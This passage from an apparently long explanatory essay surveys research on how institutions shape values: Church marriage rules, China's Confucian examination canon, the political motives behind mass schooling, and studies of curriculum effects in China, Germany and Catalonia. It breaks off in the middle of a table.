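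Passmore and Watts also question the direction of causation. The measure of exposure counts only periods when the Church's marriage rules were in force, and rulers may have adopted the rules more readily where family ties were already loose. Schulz and colleagues checked for many other explanations, including Roman influence and medieval universities, and the pattern largely held. But they acknowledge that proving the Church was the cause is difficult without a decisive natural experiment.

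The historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall (American Historical Association, 2020) doubt that the Church could have changed marriage in this way. They argue that no early medieval Church had the power to impose one set of rules on Western Europe. The records mostly cover royal and noble families, who often kept marrying close kin. Cousin marriage was also very common in Europe between 1750 and 1850, long after the supposed change.

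Ancient DNA offers some evidence of whether ordinary people had children with close relatives, because such children inherit long identical stretches of DNA from both parents. *Five centuries of consanguinity, isolation, health, and conflict in Las Gobas* reports four people with closely related parents in one medieval cemetery in northern Spain. Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021), in *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, studied 1,785 people from the last 45,000 years and found few children of first cousins or closer relatives in most ancient populations. If such marriages were already rare in Europe before Christianity, the ban on first-cousin marriage would have changed little, though the bans on marrying more distant cousins could still have weakened clans.

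## What did China's examination canon do to the values of its educated class?

The Catholic Church mostly enforced its reading of scripture with penalties, but from the fourteenth century China's emperors relied more on the reward of government office. To win office, men had to pass examinations on the Confucian classics, and examiners expected them to follow one scholar's interpretation. Confucius (551–479 BC) and his followers taught that good order depends on people improving themselves, respecting their parents and serving their rulers loyally.

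### How one commentary became the standard

That scholar was Zhu Xi (1130–1200), of the Song dynasty. Confucians had long studied the Five Classics, ancient collections of poems, speeches, rites, divination and history. Zhu Xi told students to start with four shorter texts, the Four Books: the *Analects* (sayings of Confucius), the *Mencius* (the teachings of a later follower), the *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*. His commentary presented them as one consistent programme, in which a man studies the principles behind things, corrects himself, and so becomes fit to lead a family and help govern a state. He also rearranged the *Great Learning* and wrote a new passage to replace one he believed was lost.

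The Song government banned Zhu Xi's school as "false learning" in the 1190s. The Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty made it official in 1313, when they based the examinations on the Four Books (The Pluralism Project, *Four Books*) and named Zhu Xi's commentaries as the standard. At first this changed little, because the Yuan awarded only about 1,100 of the highest degrees. *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (Elman 2014) calls the doctrine of this period orthodox "in name more than in practice." The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) awarded over 25,000 of these degrees and held examinations in every county. The Qing dynasty (1644–1911) continued the examinations until it abolished them in 1905.

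The canon constrained rulers too. Elman notes that educated men regarded a dynasty that violated classical ideals as illegitimate. The *Mencius* says that people may overthrow a tyrant, and in 1394 the first Ming emperor had scholars cut 85 passages from it, but the full text was back in use within a generation.

### What candidates did, and what they earned

A boy who hoped to compete in the examinations began by memorizing texts. Until the mid-eighteenth century, he had to master all of the Four Books and at least one of the Five Classics. If he passed the local examinations, he became a licentiate, which gave him standing but no post. Passing the provincial examination made him eligible for office. Candidates who passed the last stage, in the capital, became palace graduates, who filled most of the high posts from the late sixteenth century.

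From the late fifteenth century, candidates wrote their main answers as "eight-legged" essays. The examiner set a line from the Four Books, and the candidate restated its meaning in a sentence or two, developed it in four pairs of matching passages (the eight legs) and added a conclusion. For most of the essay he wrote in the voice of the sage who had spoken the line. If people's attitudes shift toward what they do, as in Gavrilets and Richerson's model, years of this practice would have made some candidates agree with what they wrote.

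A government post was the largest reward for passing the examinations, but Elman's encyclopedia article *Examination Systems, China* stresses that success also brought social status and legal privileges. A licentiate was exempt from labour service, and a magistrate could not have him beaten as he could an ordinary subject.

These rewards spread the canon further than a law could have. The Ming had some 20,000 officials for at least 150 million people, or one for every 7,500, too few to check what each household taught its sons. The rewards made such checks unnecessary, because families hired tutors and lineages ran schools at their own expense. The official county schools did little teaching. The state had to pay for examination halls and examiners, but it gave posts only to the winners, even though every candidate had to learn the texts. Many who failed then made a living teaching the same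 books to the next generation of candidates.

Elman gives figures for the Ming, from which the number of palace graduates per round follows:

| Stage | Number of men | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Took the local examinations | 1.5 million | Every two years |
| Went on to the provincial examinations | 75,000 | Every three years |
| Went on to the examinations in the capital | 6,000 | Every three years |
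| Became palace graduates | About 270 | Every three years |

About one candidate in twenty passed the first stage. Men could keep trying for decades, which improved their chances over a lifetime, but Elman (2013) estimates in *Civil Examinations and Meritocracy in Late Imperial China* that only 1 percent of candidates ever earned a post. The number of licentiates grew from about 30,000 in 1400, or one person in 2,200, to perhaps 500,000 in 1600, or one in 300 to 400, depending on which population estimate Elman uses. By 1850, 4.5 million men were taking the local examinations.

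The canon therefore reached far more men than the government employed, but only a small part of society. The 1.5 million candidates made up about 1 percent of the Ming population. Women could not compete, and peasants, artisans and small traders, who made up about 90 percent of the population, could rarely afford the education. Even so, Elman judges that more literate Chinese had access to the classics than literate Europeans had to the Bible.

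A weakness of the reward was that examiners could mark only what a candidate wrote. They had too many essays to read each one carefully, and their rankings were haphazard. Elman warns against seeing the system as an attempt to impose "mindless orthodoxy from above." The examinations also did not crowd out everything that earned no marks. Educated men kept writing poetry between 1370 and 1756, when the state left it out of the examinations.

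### Rebellion, schooling and poetry

In *Can cultural norms reduce conflicts?*, the economists Kung and Ma (2014) tried to measure the effect of Confucian teaching by studying peasant rebellions in Qing counties between about 1651 and 1910. Crop failures set off rebellions, but significantly less so in counties with stronger Confucian norms. To illustrate with invented figures, if a failed harvest raised the chance of a rebellion from 1 to 5 percent where norms were weak, but from 1 to 3 percent where they were strong, the stronger norms would have halved the effect of the bad harvest.

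Kung and Ma could not observe norms directly, so they used the presence of Confucian temples and of "chaste women", mainly widows honoured for refusing to remarry. A rich county might have built more temples and also stored more grain. A rebellious county might have been less willing to pay for temples. To address the second problem, Kung and Ma used the distribution of Confucian sages who lived between 500 BC and AD 550, long before any Qing rebellion. That helps only if the sages' home counties did not differ in some other way that also made rebellion less likely, such as having better land.

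Confucian temples may not be a good measure of obedience, either. Emperors claimed to rule with Heaven's approval, and many people took an eclipse as a sign of its displeasure. In an early draft of the research published as *Eclipses and the Memory of Revolutions* (Miao, Ponticelli and Shao, 2021), counties in the path of a total eclipse were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to see a rebellion that year than others in the same province, and the effect was larger in counties with a Confucian temple. The same tradition apparently discouraged revolt after a bad harvest and encouraged it after an eclipse. Both studies measure rebellion, and most rebels had never sat an examination.

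The best-known study of the examinations themselves, Chen, Kung and Ma's *Long Live Keju! The Persistent Effects of China's Civil Examination System* (2020), measures schooling. It compares 278 prefectures by how many palace graduates each produced under the Ming and Qing, relative to population. Doubling that ratio is associated with 8.5 percent more years of schooling in 2010, or about nine months more where the average is nine years. To test whether the link was causal, Chen and colleagues used the location of pine and bamboo, the raw materials for ink and paper. Prefectures with easy access to both could print textbooks cheaply, which helped their candidates for reasons unrelated to how much local families already valued learning.

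Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to several factors, including school buildings, social ties and values handed down in families. At most, then, their result shows that the examinations taught people to value education. It can't show whether those people accepted Zhu Xi's views on loyalty or the family.

In *The Exam that Broke Society*, Huang (2023) makes the much broader claim that the examinations taught deference to authority and, by drawing the most talented men into government, deprived organized religion, commerce and independent intellectuals of potential leaders. Elman's figures count against the second part of this claim. Most candidates failed, so the system also supplied society with classically educated doctors, merchants, printers and Buddhist priests.

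The most direct evidence on deference comes from poems. Xue (2026), in *History as Evolution*, used language models to classify a large body of Chinese poetry by theme, calculated the share of each poet's work that touched on each theme, and averaged these shares by century from 500 to 1900. Favourable references to emperors declined over the long run. The decline is less clear when Xue leaves out poets who held office, so part of it seems to come from poets close to government, whom the examinations should have made most deferential. Open criticism of emperors stayed rare throughout, perhaps because it was dangerous.

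The trend in filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, is more consistent with the idea that the canon spread its values. Poets mentioned filial piety more often from around the Song into the early Ming. But the sharpest rise came between the groups that Xue dates to 1100 and 1200, mostly too early for the edict of 1313 to have caused it. The examinations may have helped to sustain a value that was already spreading. Poets were an educated minority who followed literary conventions, so these trends are weak evidence of what villagers valued. The trends are also averages, so they don't show whether poets' values became more alike.

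### Dissent inside and outside the examinations

Wang Yangming (1472–1528), the most influential critic of Zhu Xi under the Ming, was himself a palace graduate. He recalled that as a young man he had tried to follow Zhu Xi's advice to study the principles in things. He contemplated bamboo and fell ill after seven days. He came to believe that everyone is born knowing right from wrong and has to act on that knowledge, which made years of book learning much less important. He also rejected Zhu Xi's version of the *Great Learning* in favour of the older text.

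Wang and his followers opened schools for commoners on a larger scale than anyone before them. Many scholars accused them of heresy, but in 1584 the court honoured Wang with a place in the Confucian temple. Other dissenters gathered in private academies, which numbered between 1,000 and 2,000 by the end of the Ming. Some were punished for dissenting, including the politically outspoken Donglin Academy, which the court suppressed.

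Under the Qing, scholars of the "evidential research" movement challenged the texts by using the history of words, places and dates to establish what the ancients had really written. Yan Ruoqu (1636–1704) showed that part of the *Documents*, one of the Five Classics, was a later forgery. The forged part included a passage on the moral mind that Zhu Xi's followers treated as a foundation of their teaching. Dai Zhen (1724–1777) attacked the values that people drew from Zhu Xi. He complained that the powerful called their own opinions "principle" and used them to condemn the weak. He also complained that people pity a man who dies under the law but not one who dies under principle.

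Their methods gradually entered the examinations. Officials debated changes to the curriculum from the 1740s, and by the late eighteenth century examiners who admired the new scholarship were asking about it in the policy questions. In 1787 the court required candidates to know all Five Classics, partly to make the examinations harder as the number of candidates grew. But Zhu Xi's reading of the Four Books remained the standard for the main essays, and the forged chapters stayed in the curriculum, so a candidate could learn one account of the classics to pass while believing another.

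Most people practised several religions at once. Families called on Buddhist monks and Daoist priests for funerals, made offerings to local gods and honoured their ancestors, usually without feeling that they had to choose. Elman describes examination candidates, too, visiting temples and searching their dreams for signs that they would pass. The state sponsored moral lectures and rituals for commoners, but these competed with religious practices that the examination canon did not govern.

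### Did Confucian values become locked in?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses Confucianism as an example of values becoming entrenched. Before China's unification in 221 BC, Confucians competed with several other schools of thought. The Qin dynasty tried to impose one of these rivals, Legalism, but soon fell, and the Han dynasty later gave Confucianism official backing. MacAskill compares the early period to molten glass and writes that by the Song dynasty "the glass had cooled and set" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). He allows that ideas could still change, though with much more difficulty. The post criticizes him for never offering a way to measure how open to change a society is.

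MacAskill is right that the competition narrowed. The Mohists, who taught equal concern for everyone, had disappeared as an organized school long before the Song. Under the Ming and Qing, anyone seeking high office through the examinations had to argue from the Confucian classics, whatever he privately thought of them.

The Song dynasty is an odd date for Confucian values to have become fixed, because Zhu Xi and his predecessors remade the doctrine during that period. His version was still under a government ban a century before the Mongols adopted it. Its practical demands also changed afterwards. Carlitz (1997), in *Shrines, Governing-Class Identity, and the Cult of Widow Fidelity in Mid-Ming Jiangnan*, shows that the Ming gave new prominence to widows' loyalty to their dead husbands. Writers had praised that virtue for centuries, so the change needed no new language, and someone comparing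 only the texts could easily miss it.

The economists Jia and Kung (2025), in *The Culture and Institutions of Confucianism*, describe Confucianism as abstract and many-sided, which probably left room for different interpretations at different times. They caution against using it to explain in hindsight why China did not industrialize first or become a democracy. MacAskill's example is good evidence that a state can keep rival schools out of power for centuries, but weaker evidence that the winning school's values stop changing, since Wang Yangming and Dai Zhen drew very different lessons from the same books.

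## Why did states build mass schooling, and what values did they mean to teach?

China's emperors rewarded men for learning the canon but left families to pay for the teaching, so only a small minority learned it well. From the eighteenth century, states in Europe and later in the Americas tried to school nearly every child, which meant paying for schools, teachers and inspectors. Most of these governments did not depend on poor people's votes when they started doing this. Researchers disagree about why they spent so much on educating the children of peasants and labourers.

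### How a state makes its teachers agree

A country with thousands of village schools has thousands of teachers, who could each pass on different values. To turn them into a single source, the state has to control who teaches and what they teach. *Education or Indoctrination?*, by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022), describes how governments in Europe and Latin America did this. They trained teachers in state-supervised colleges and checked their moral character. They wrote a national curriculum, specified the textbooks and sent inspectors to see that teachers complied. They made attendance compulsory, and many also insisted on one language. Reformers also expected children to learn the habit of obedience from daily routines, such as marching in silence from the classroom to the break room.

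Frederick II of Prussia made primary school compulsory in the countryside in 1763. His advisers wanted it to teach "loyalty, obedience and devotion to the king." Frederick wanted village children to learn enough morality to keep them from stealing or murdering, but not so much that they would leave for the towns to become clerks. His advisers' solution was a separate rural curriculum that would be worthless to anyone seeking a city job, according to Paglayan's account, quoted in *Obedience School*, Econlib's review of her later book. Prussia therefore meant schooling to make peasants more alike without making them more like townspeople.

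The reformer Johann Felbiger argued that force would not produce lasting obedience, and that pupils would obey when nobody was making them only if they believed it was right. Many Prussian villages were slow to comply with the decree, but officials from France, the United States and Argentina later toured Prussia's schools and recommended them at home.

France built most of its school system half a century before the Ferry laws. The Guizot Law of 1833 required towns to maintain a primary school and each department (an administrative district) to have a teacher training college. By Paglayan's figures, enrolment rose from 32 percent in 1832 to 71 percent by 1848. The Guizot Law put religion at the centre of moral teaching. The Ferry law of 1882, which covered children from six to thirteen, replaced religious lessons with "moral and civic" ones.

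Ferry was cautious about what those lessons should contain. In an 1883 letter, he told teachers to ask themselves, before teaching a moral rule, whether any father listening could object in good faith. Teachers in each district proposed a list of textbooks for education officials to approve, rather than the state prescribing a single book, so Fouillée's book became dominant largely because teachers kept choosing it.

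### Did the schools turn peasants into Frenchmen?

Eugen Weber, whose maps of unpatriotic districts Maillard discusses, wrote the classic account of what followed, *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976). He argued that in 1870 much of the countryside barely belonged to a French nation. An official survey of 1863 had found that nobody spoke French in 8,381 of the country's 37,510 communes (the smallest units of local government). By 1914, in Weber's account, most country people spoke French and thought of themselves as French. He credited roads, railways, markets and military service as well as schools. Families that never left their valley had little use for French lessons until their sons went away to the army and strangers came to buy cattle.

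Critics think Weber underestimated how much rural people already felt part of the nation before 1870. Much of his evidence came from the poor and remote south, west and centre, while other regions had long been more involved in national life. Even in the south, thousands of villagers took up arms in 1851 to defend the republic against Louis-Napoleon's coup, which suggests they were not indifferent to national politics. The historian Peter Sahlins found that villagers in a Pyrenean valley divided by the Spanish border were calling themselves French or Spanish long before 1870, often because it helped them in disputes with their neighbours.

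Jean-François Chanet questioned Weber's account of the schools. He found that many teachers under the Third Republic used local history and geography to introduce the nation, and that some tolerated the local language. Weber's critics accept that rural France changed before 1914, but they attribute less of the change to the schools. Nobody can say exactly how much the schools contributed, because the railways and the army arrived in the same decades.

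### Skills, votes or obedience

Industry's need for skilled workers explains the growth of mass schooling better in the twentieth century than before it. England, the first country to industrialize, trailed the rest of Europe in primary schooling, while Prussia and Austria began to expand it before they industrialized. Paglayan adds that most economic historians think the first Industrial Revolution did not require a skilled workforce. In the twentieth century, however, the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asian states in the 1950s expanded primary schooling to support industrial plans.

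The philosopher Ernest Gellner argued more broadly that industrial societies need workers who share a language and a culture. According to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025), Paglayan rejects Gellner's claim that industrialization required education but accepts that it required a docile working class. Employers and rulers could therefore have wanted the same lessons for different reasons, and we can't tell from a curriculum full of moral instruction whose reasons counted for more.

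Primary schooling mostly spread before democracy, which is evidence against the argument of many political economists that it spread because poor people won the vote and demanded it. In Europe and Latin America, as Paglayan points out, most children were in primary school before democracy arrived. Central governments there had begun to intervene in primary schooling an average of 107 years before democracy. Among countries worldwide that became democratic between 1820 and 2010, average enrolment was 60 percent two decades before the first transition and 70 percent just before it, and it grew no faster afterwards.

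Some earlier studies concluded that democracy expanded primary schooling because they compared countries before and after democratization without allowing for the rise in enrolment that also occurred in dictatorships. Democracy did expand primary schooling where most children had lacked it, but only about a quarter of the countries that democratized were in that position. Where most children already had primary schooling, new democracies expanded secondary schooling. France partly fits the older view, since deputies elected by universal male suffrage passed the Ferry laws, but most French children were already in school by then.

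Rulers may instead have wanted to shape what people valued. Theories differ over whether they sought unity or obedience. Weber and Gellner emphasized unity, meaning a common language and national identity. Some economists add that rulers wanted patriotic soldiers, and wars between European states do predict school reforms. But France passed the Guizot Law in peacetime, and Frederick II had already approved similar plans in 1754, before the Seven Years' War but after a series of peasant rebellions.

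Paglayan argues that violent uprisings were an important and neglected cause of mass schooling. In peaceful times, elites see schooling the poor as expensive and its benefits as distant. An uprising persuades elites that the masses are more dangerous than they had thought and that soldiers may not be able to contain them. Teaching children to respect authority then seems to elites to be worth the money.

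### What happened after civil wars

Paglayan tested this with enrolment figures for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 2015. Twelve of them had a civil war and were undemocratic before, during and after it. Enrolment in these twelve averaged 20 percent just before the war. Within twenty years of the war's start, it was 11.2 percentage points higher than it would have been had it followed the trend in countries without a civil war.

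The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did in the ten years before the wars. It passes some checks. Banking crises had no such effect, for example, so the result probably doesn't reflect crises in general. But twelve wars is a small sample, and Paglayan acknowledges that these countries may have been changing in other ways at the same time. Enrolment depends on whether parents send their children as well as on what the state provides.

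Paglayan therefore looked more closely at Chile, where a rebellion in the mining province of Atacama grew into a civil war in 1859. Congress had failed to pass school bills in 1843 and 1849. A month after the war ended, President Manuel Montt told Congress that ignorance had caused much of the disorder and asked for schools that would correct the masses' "bad habits." Congress passed a national school law in 1860. The government began to carry it out in 1863 and opened schools fastest in Atacama. By comparing the province with a weighted combination of others, Paglayan estimates that Atacama would have had 26 percent fewer state schools without the rebellion.

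Several other explanations fit Chile poorly. The government gave the rebels strongly Catholic schools, which would hardly have appeased them, since they opposed the Church's role in politics. A need to train miners would have applied equally to neighbouring Coquimbo, which also mined copper and silver, but the government had easily defeated the rebels there and opened fewer schools. Extra money doesn't explain the schools either, because the government's revenue fell between 1859 and 1864.

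Montt's speech is weaker evidence because he was trying to get a law through Congress and had reason to stress whatever frightened its members most, whether or not it was his own main motive. Still, his argument seems to have succeeded where years of peacetime advocacy had failed. Paglayan claims only to explain why governments built schools, and she leaves open whether the pupils became more obedient.

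### Objections to Paglayan's account

Paglayan extended the argument in a book, *Raised to Obey* (2024). In *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* (Education Next), the historian Jonathan Zimmerman praises the book but says it never makes clear who counts as an elite or how we can know what elites wanted. He also points out that many poor and Black Americans were eager for public schools, which they saw as a way to better their lives. He finds her American evidence selective. For instance, she quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as guardians of order, but not his view that they should teach citizens to watch their leaders.

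Her evidence from Chile is a partial answer to the point about demand. Chilean inspectors kept reporting that parents' indifference was the greatest obstacle to schooling, and Congress apparently believed them, so it was probably not responding to popular pressure. But the inspectors worked for the state, and their reports are poor evidence of what parents wanted. The government may therefore have built schools to control people who valued schooling for other reasons, and those parents may have made the policy far easier to carry out.

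The United States is harder to explain with Paglayan's argument. Almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools took off, and the country never adopted a national curriculum. Zimmerman notes that the American Civil War did not set off the kind of state effort to build schools that followed civil wars elsewhere. Paglayan cites research linking early state school laws to rebellions in the 1780s and 1790s, but as an illustration, not as a test of her argument.

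Reviewers are also less persuaded by what she says about schools today. Girardot, writing for her university's news site, summarizes her view that schools around the world still fail to develop critical thinking. Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, a review of the book, calls the historical evidence "novel and powerful" but suggests that she may blame indoctrination for too much of what happens in modern classrooms. Schools can keep old routines after people have forgotten their original purpose.

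### Rulers who expect to lose power

In a 2021 model, the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Bryony Reich examine when a ruler gains from using schools to make citizens more alike. A secure dictator can impose the policy he prefers whatever the public thinks, so he has little reason to try to change its views. A dictator who expects democracy has much more reason, because voters will soon choose the policy themselves.

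In a simplified version of the model, the five citizens from the first section have scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the ruler's own position is 9. Under democracy the middle voter decides, so policy moves to 5, four points from what the ruler wants. If schools first bring everyone halfway toward the ruler, the scores become 5.5, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8.5, and policy moves only to 7, two points from what he wants. If building the schools is as bad for him as policy moving half a point further away, they are worth building once he thinks the chance of democracy is above 25 percent. The schools also make the citizens more alike, as listeners become in the averaging model.

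Alesina and colleagues support the model with historical cases and with correlations across a large sample of countries between 1925 and 2014. These correlations can't show that fear of democracy caused the schooling, because schooling might have helped bring about democracy, or growing prosperity might have encouraged both.

The longer enrolment record gives the model mixed support. In countries that became democratic between 1820 and 1945, enrolment had been growing faster beforehand than in countries that stayed undemocratic, and the gap stopped widening once democracy arrived, roughly as the model predicts. For transitions after 1945, however, enrolment had grown no faster beforehand than elsewhere. The test is also imperfect, because the comparison group includes any country whose ruler feared democracy and managed to prevent it.

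### Centralized curricula today

The Varieties of Indoctrination dataset (V-Indoc) shows how much control modern states have over what schools teach. In it, 760 education experts rated conditions in 160 countries for the years 1945 to 2021. Its measure of curricular centralization combines ratings of whether national authorities set the curriculum and whether they must approve textbooks, and runs from 0 (fully local) to 1 (fully national).

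Democracies centralize less on average, but the difference is modest. After adjustment for income, population, region and other factors, a strongly democratic country would score about 0.47 between 1960 and 2013, and a strongly undemocratic one about 0.60. When a country became independent matters more. Those that did so between 1945 and 1990 would score about 0.71 and the rest about 0.45, perhaps because new states were trying to unite people who had little in common except a former colonial ruler. Individual countries overlap a good deal, as these scores for 2010 show:

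| Democracies | Score | Autocracies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.29 | Equatorial Guinea | 0.55 |
| Norway | 0.36 | Uganda | 0.62 |
| Peru | 0.53 | Zimbabwe | 0.66 |
| South Africa | 0.65 | Azerbaijan | 0.78 |

The United States, Canada and Australia, where states or provinces run the schools, score close to 0. Political change can alter a country's score quickly. Czechoslovakia's fell from 0.88 in 1989 to 0.44 in 1990, as communist rule ended. The world average has risen since 1960, despite decades of advice from the World Bank and others to give local schools more say.

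A broader V-Indoc index, "indoctrination potential", adds the state's control over teachers and the effort that schools put into political education. In 2021 North Korea scored 0.93 and China 0.87, but Norway, at 0.57, was also above the world average. V-Indoc separately rates the content of teaching, including whether pupils hear more than one view and can discuss what they learn. Established democracies generally score high on this measure of democratic content, while North Korea scores 0.03. So a democracy can use many of the same methods as a dictatorship to teach pupils to question their government. The ratings are judgments by a median of five experts per country and year. They describe what states try to teach and don't measure whether pupils come to believe it.

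## Did state curricula change what pupils believed?

Between 2004 and 2010, China replaced the politics textbooks in its senior high schools, starting in some places before others. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this staggered reform as a natural experiment to measure how the new books affected students' political views. Their study is probably the most convincing test of a state curriculum's effect on what pupils believe.

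### China's new politics textbooks

The Chinese government said openly that it wanted students to trust its institutions, accept "socialist democracy" (in which citizens take part but the Communist Party keeps power) and see the advantages of a state-guided economy. It also wanted them to identify with a nation that included ethnic minorities and to care about the environment. The chair of the committee that rewrote the politics textbook predicted that the new book would "influence an entire generation of young people."

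The books' wording changed to match. The old books used the word "election" twice and the new ones 120 times. "Democracy" rose from 11 uses to 282. "Market economy" fell from 208 uses to 67, even though the new books were about a fifth longer. New passages described state-owned enterprises as the backbone of the economy and warned that political participation without the Party's leadership would be disorderly.

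Four provinces introduced the books in 2004, and every other province except Shanghai followed over the next six years. In each province, only students starting senior high school received them. Students a year ahead kept the old books, and the university entrance exam tested each year group on the books it had used.

Views may change from year to year for reasons other than the textbooks, so Cantoni and colleagues compared provinces as well as adjacent year groups within each province. Suppose average trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.3 between two year groups in a province that changed its books between them, and from 3.1 to 3.2 in a province that didn't (the figures are invented). Something other than the books presumably raised trust by 0.1 in both provinces, so the estimated effect of the books is 0.2. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that trust would have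 changed equally in both provinces without the reform. Richer provinces tended to adopt the books earlier, which could have made this assumption false. But views were not already moving toward the government's before the books arrived, and most of the shift appeared with the first year group to use them.

In spring 2013, Cantoni and colleagues emailed every undergraduate at Peking University and offered to pay them to complete a survey. Just under a fifth, nearly 2,000 students, took part. They had started senior high school roughly four to seven years earlier, so the survey measured only effects that had lasted that long.

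| Subject of the questions | Shift toward the government's message (standard deviations) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, courts, police and army | 0.25 | Yes |
| Whether officials are honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | Yes |
| How democratic China is | 0.21 | Yes |
| Doubts about letting ordinary people decide | 0.16 | Borderline |
| Doubts about free markets | 0.19 | Yes |
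| Views of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | No |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a citizen of the world | 0.07 | No |
| Protecting the environment | −0.16 | No |

These shifts are modest. If trust follows a bell curve, a student taught from the new books would trust officials more than an otherwise similar student taught from the old ones about 57 percent of the time. But the shifts are sizable relative to the influence of family. In a VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the paper, Cantoni and colleagues reported that the new books moved students' views of Chinese democracy by about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for having parents in the Communist Party.

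The median persuasion rate across all questions was 8 percent, and the rate was above 20 percent for more than a quarter of them. (The VoxEU summary gives a typical rate of around 20 percent.) The equivalent figure for Fox News is 3 to 8 percent. But unlike television viewers, who can change the channel, these students had to study the books for an exam.

The new books also made students' views more alike on at least one question. The persuasion rate for doubts about free markets implies that about 64 percent of students would have had such doubts without the new books and about 72 percent with them, so two students picked at random would disagree 40 percent of the time instead of 46 percent. For most questions, Cantoni and colleagues report only how the average answer moved.

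Some of the results are fragile. Students from one province share local events that may affect all their answers, so 2,000 students from 29 provinces provide less evidence than 2,000 unrelated students would. When Cantoni and colleagues allowed for this, the probability of seeing a shift in trust this large by chance rose from 0.6 percent to about 6 percent. When they let each province follow its own trend, the shift in how democratic students thought China was fell from 0.21 to 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero, while the shifts in trust and in doubts about markets hardly changed.

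Peking University students are also unusual. They excelled at school, so they probably knew the textbooks better than most, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere. But they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make it smaller.

### Did the students mean it?

Students who had spent years learning what examiners wanted might have repeated it in the survey. Cantoni and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for opinions that no exam had tested, such as how far students trusted the police, and by letting them answer privately online. Students' answers did not cluster around one safe choice. About 65 percent rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, and more students gave the police a 2 than a 5. The most common rating for local government was 3 with both the old and new books, but the share choosing 4 was nearly 12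 percentage points higher with the new ones. Students who disliked taking risks, and so had the most reason to give safe answers, responded to the new books no differently from other students.

A cautious student could still have answered 4 instead of 3 without feeling more trust. The survey came through the university's email list, and some students may have doubted the promise of confidentiality. Cantoni and colleagues accept that a curriculum can change what people think is acceptable to say, and point out that this could affect political debate even if private opinions stayed the same.

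If anything, students' answers about the environment moved away from the official message, which would be odd if they were just reciting it. But the new textbooks used the term "environmental protection" only four times, so many students may not have known that there was an expected answer.

Some of the change may also have come from students learning facts. Students who used the new books were 8 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village head. Someone who learns this might sincerely think China is more democratic without accepting anything else in the book.

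The results for behaviour, which is harder to fake than stated beliefs, are mixed. Students taught from the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have invested in stocks, which fits their greater doubts about markets, though only about a tenth of the sample had ever invested. The survey found no sign that they were more likely to vote, join the Party or work with classmates from ethnic minorities. But they had few opportunities for political action, since Beijing's last local election had taken place before the youngest of them arrived.

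Cantoni and colleagues therefore looked at older mainland Chinese in the Asian Barometer, an international opinion survey. Among those with at least twelve years of schooling, people whose trust in local officials was one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points less likely to have attended a protest, compared with an average of about 3 percent. From this, the researchers estimate that the new textbooks might eventually make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. This estimate is speculative because people who trust officials may avoid protests for reasons that a textbook wouldn't change.

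### When Germany changed its lessons

For decades, most pupils in West Germany took Protestant or Catholic religion as an ordinary subject. Between 1972 and 2004, one state after another allowed them to take ethics instead. In *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, Benjamin Arold, Ludger Woessmann and Larissa Zierow (2022) again used difference in differences, comparing adults who had attended school before the change in their state with those who had attended after it.

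Adults who had been given the choice prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to belong to one. The effects were modest, with the share who called themselves religious falling by a few percentage points. These answers are more likely to be sincere than those in China, because people gave them long after anyone had graded them on religion. Church membership is also better evidence of commitment than an opinion in a survey, because members in Germany pay a church tax.

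The change was also associated with less traditional views of gender roles, fewer marriages and children, and higher earnings. Arold and colleagues found no effect on broader ethical or political values, perhaps because the ethics classes taught much the same values. Religious instruction therefore seems to have made pupils more religious without noticeably changing their other moral views.

East Germany's schools dropped socialist teaching after reunification in 1990. *Long-lasting effects of socialist education* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella, 2016) compares children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. Those born just before it started a year earlier, so they had one more year of socialist schooling by the time the system changed. That extra year reduced the chance of getting a university degree and affected men's jobs well into adulthood.

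This is good evidence that the schools changed people's lives, but Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella measured degrees and jobs, not beliefs. Socialist schools also selected and graded pupils by their own criteria, so the effect may not have come from what they taught about politics.

### Did Catalan schools make people feel Catalan?

Under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, schools in Catalonia taught only in Spanish. In 1983 the new regional government began to make Catalan the main language of instruction. *Education, language and identity* (Clots-Figueras and Masella, 2013) found that people who had spent more years in the reformed schools felt more Catalan, apparently even if their parents had no Catalan origins. *Compulsory language educational policies and identity formation* (Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues) compared Catalonia, where the reform was compulsory, with the Basque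 Country, where parents could choose the language of schooling. It also found an effect on identity in Catalonia.

Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025), in *Bilingual Education and Identity*, dispute the Catalan result. Clots-Figueras and Masella used a single survey from 2001, in which the people with the most Catalan schooling were also the youngest. To separate the effects of schooling and age, they had to assume how identity changes with age, and they chose a curve that could change direction three times. When Caminal and colleagues used a curve that changes direction only once, the effect of schooling disappeared from the same data.

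The two teams also define identity differently. Respondents could say that they felt only Spanish, more Spanish than Catalan, equally both, more Catalan than Spanish, or only Catalan. In one of their measures, Clots-Figueras and Masella counted the last three groups, 87 percent of their sample, as having a Catalan identity. A shift from feeling mostly Spanish to feeling equally both would therefore have counted as a gain for Catalan identity, though it could as easily mean that Catalonia had become less divided.

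Caminal and colleagues used surveys from 2014 to 2020, with about 18,000 people, and focused on those who felt only Catalan. Because people born in the same year answered at different ages, they could separate schooling from age more reliably. They found the following changes after ten years of schooling in both languages:

| Group | Felt only Catalan without the reform | Estimated change after ten years |
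|---|---|---|
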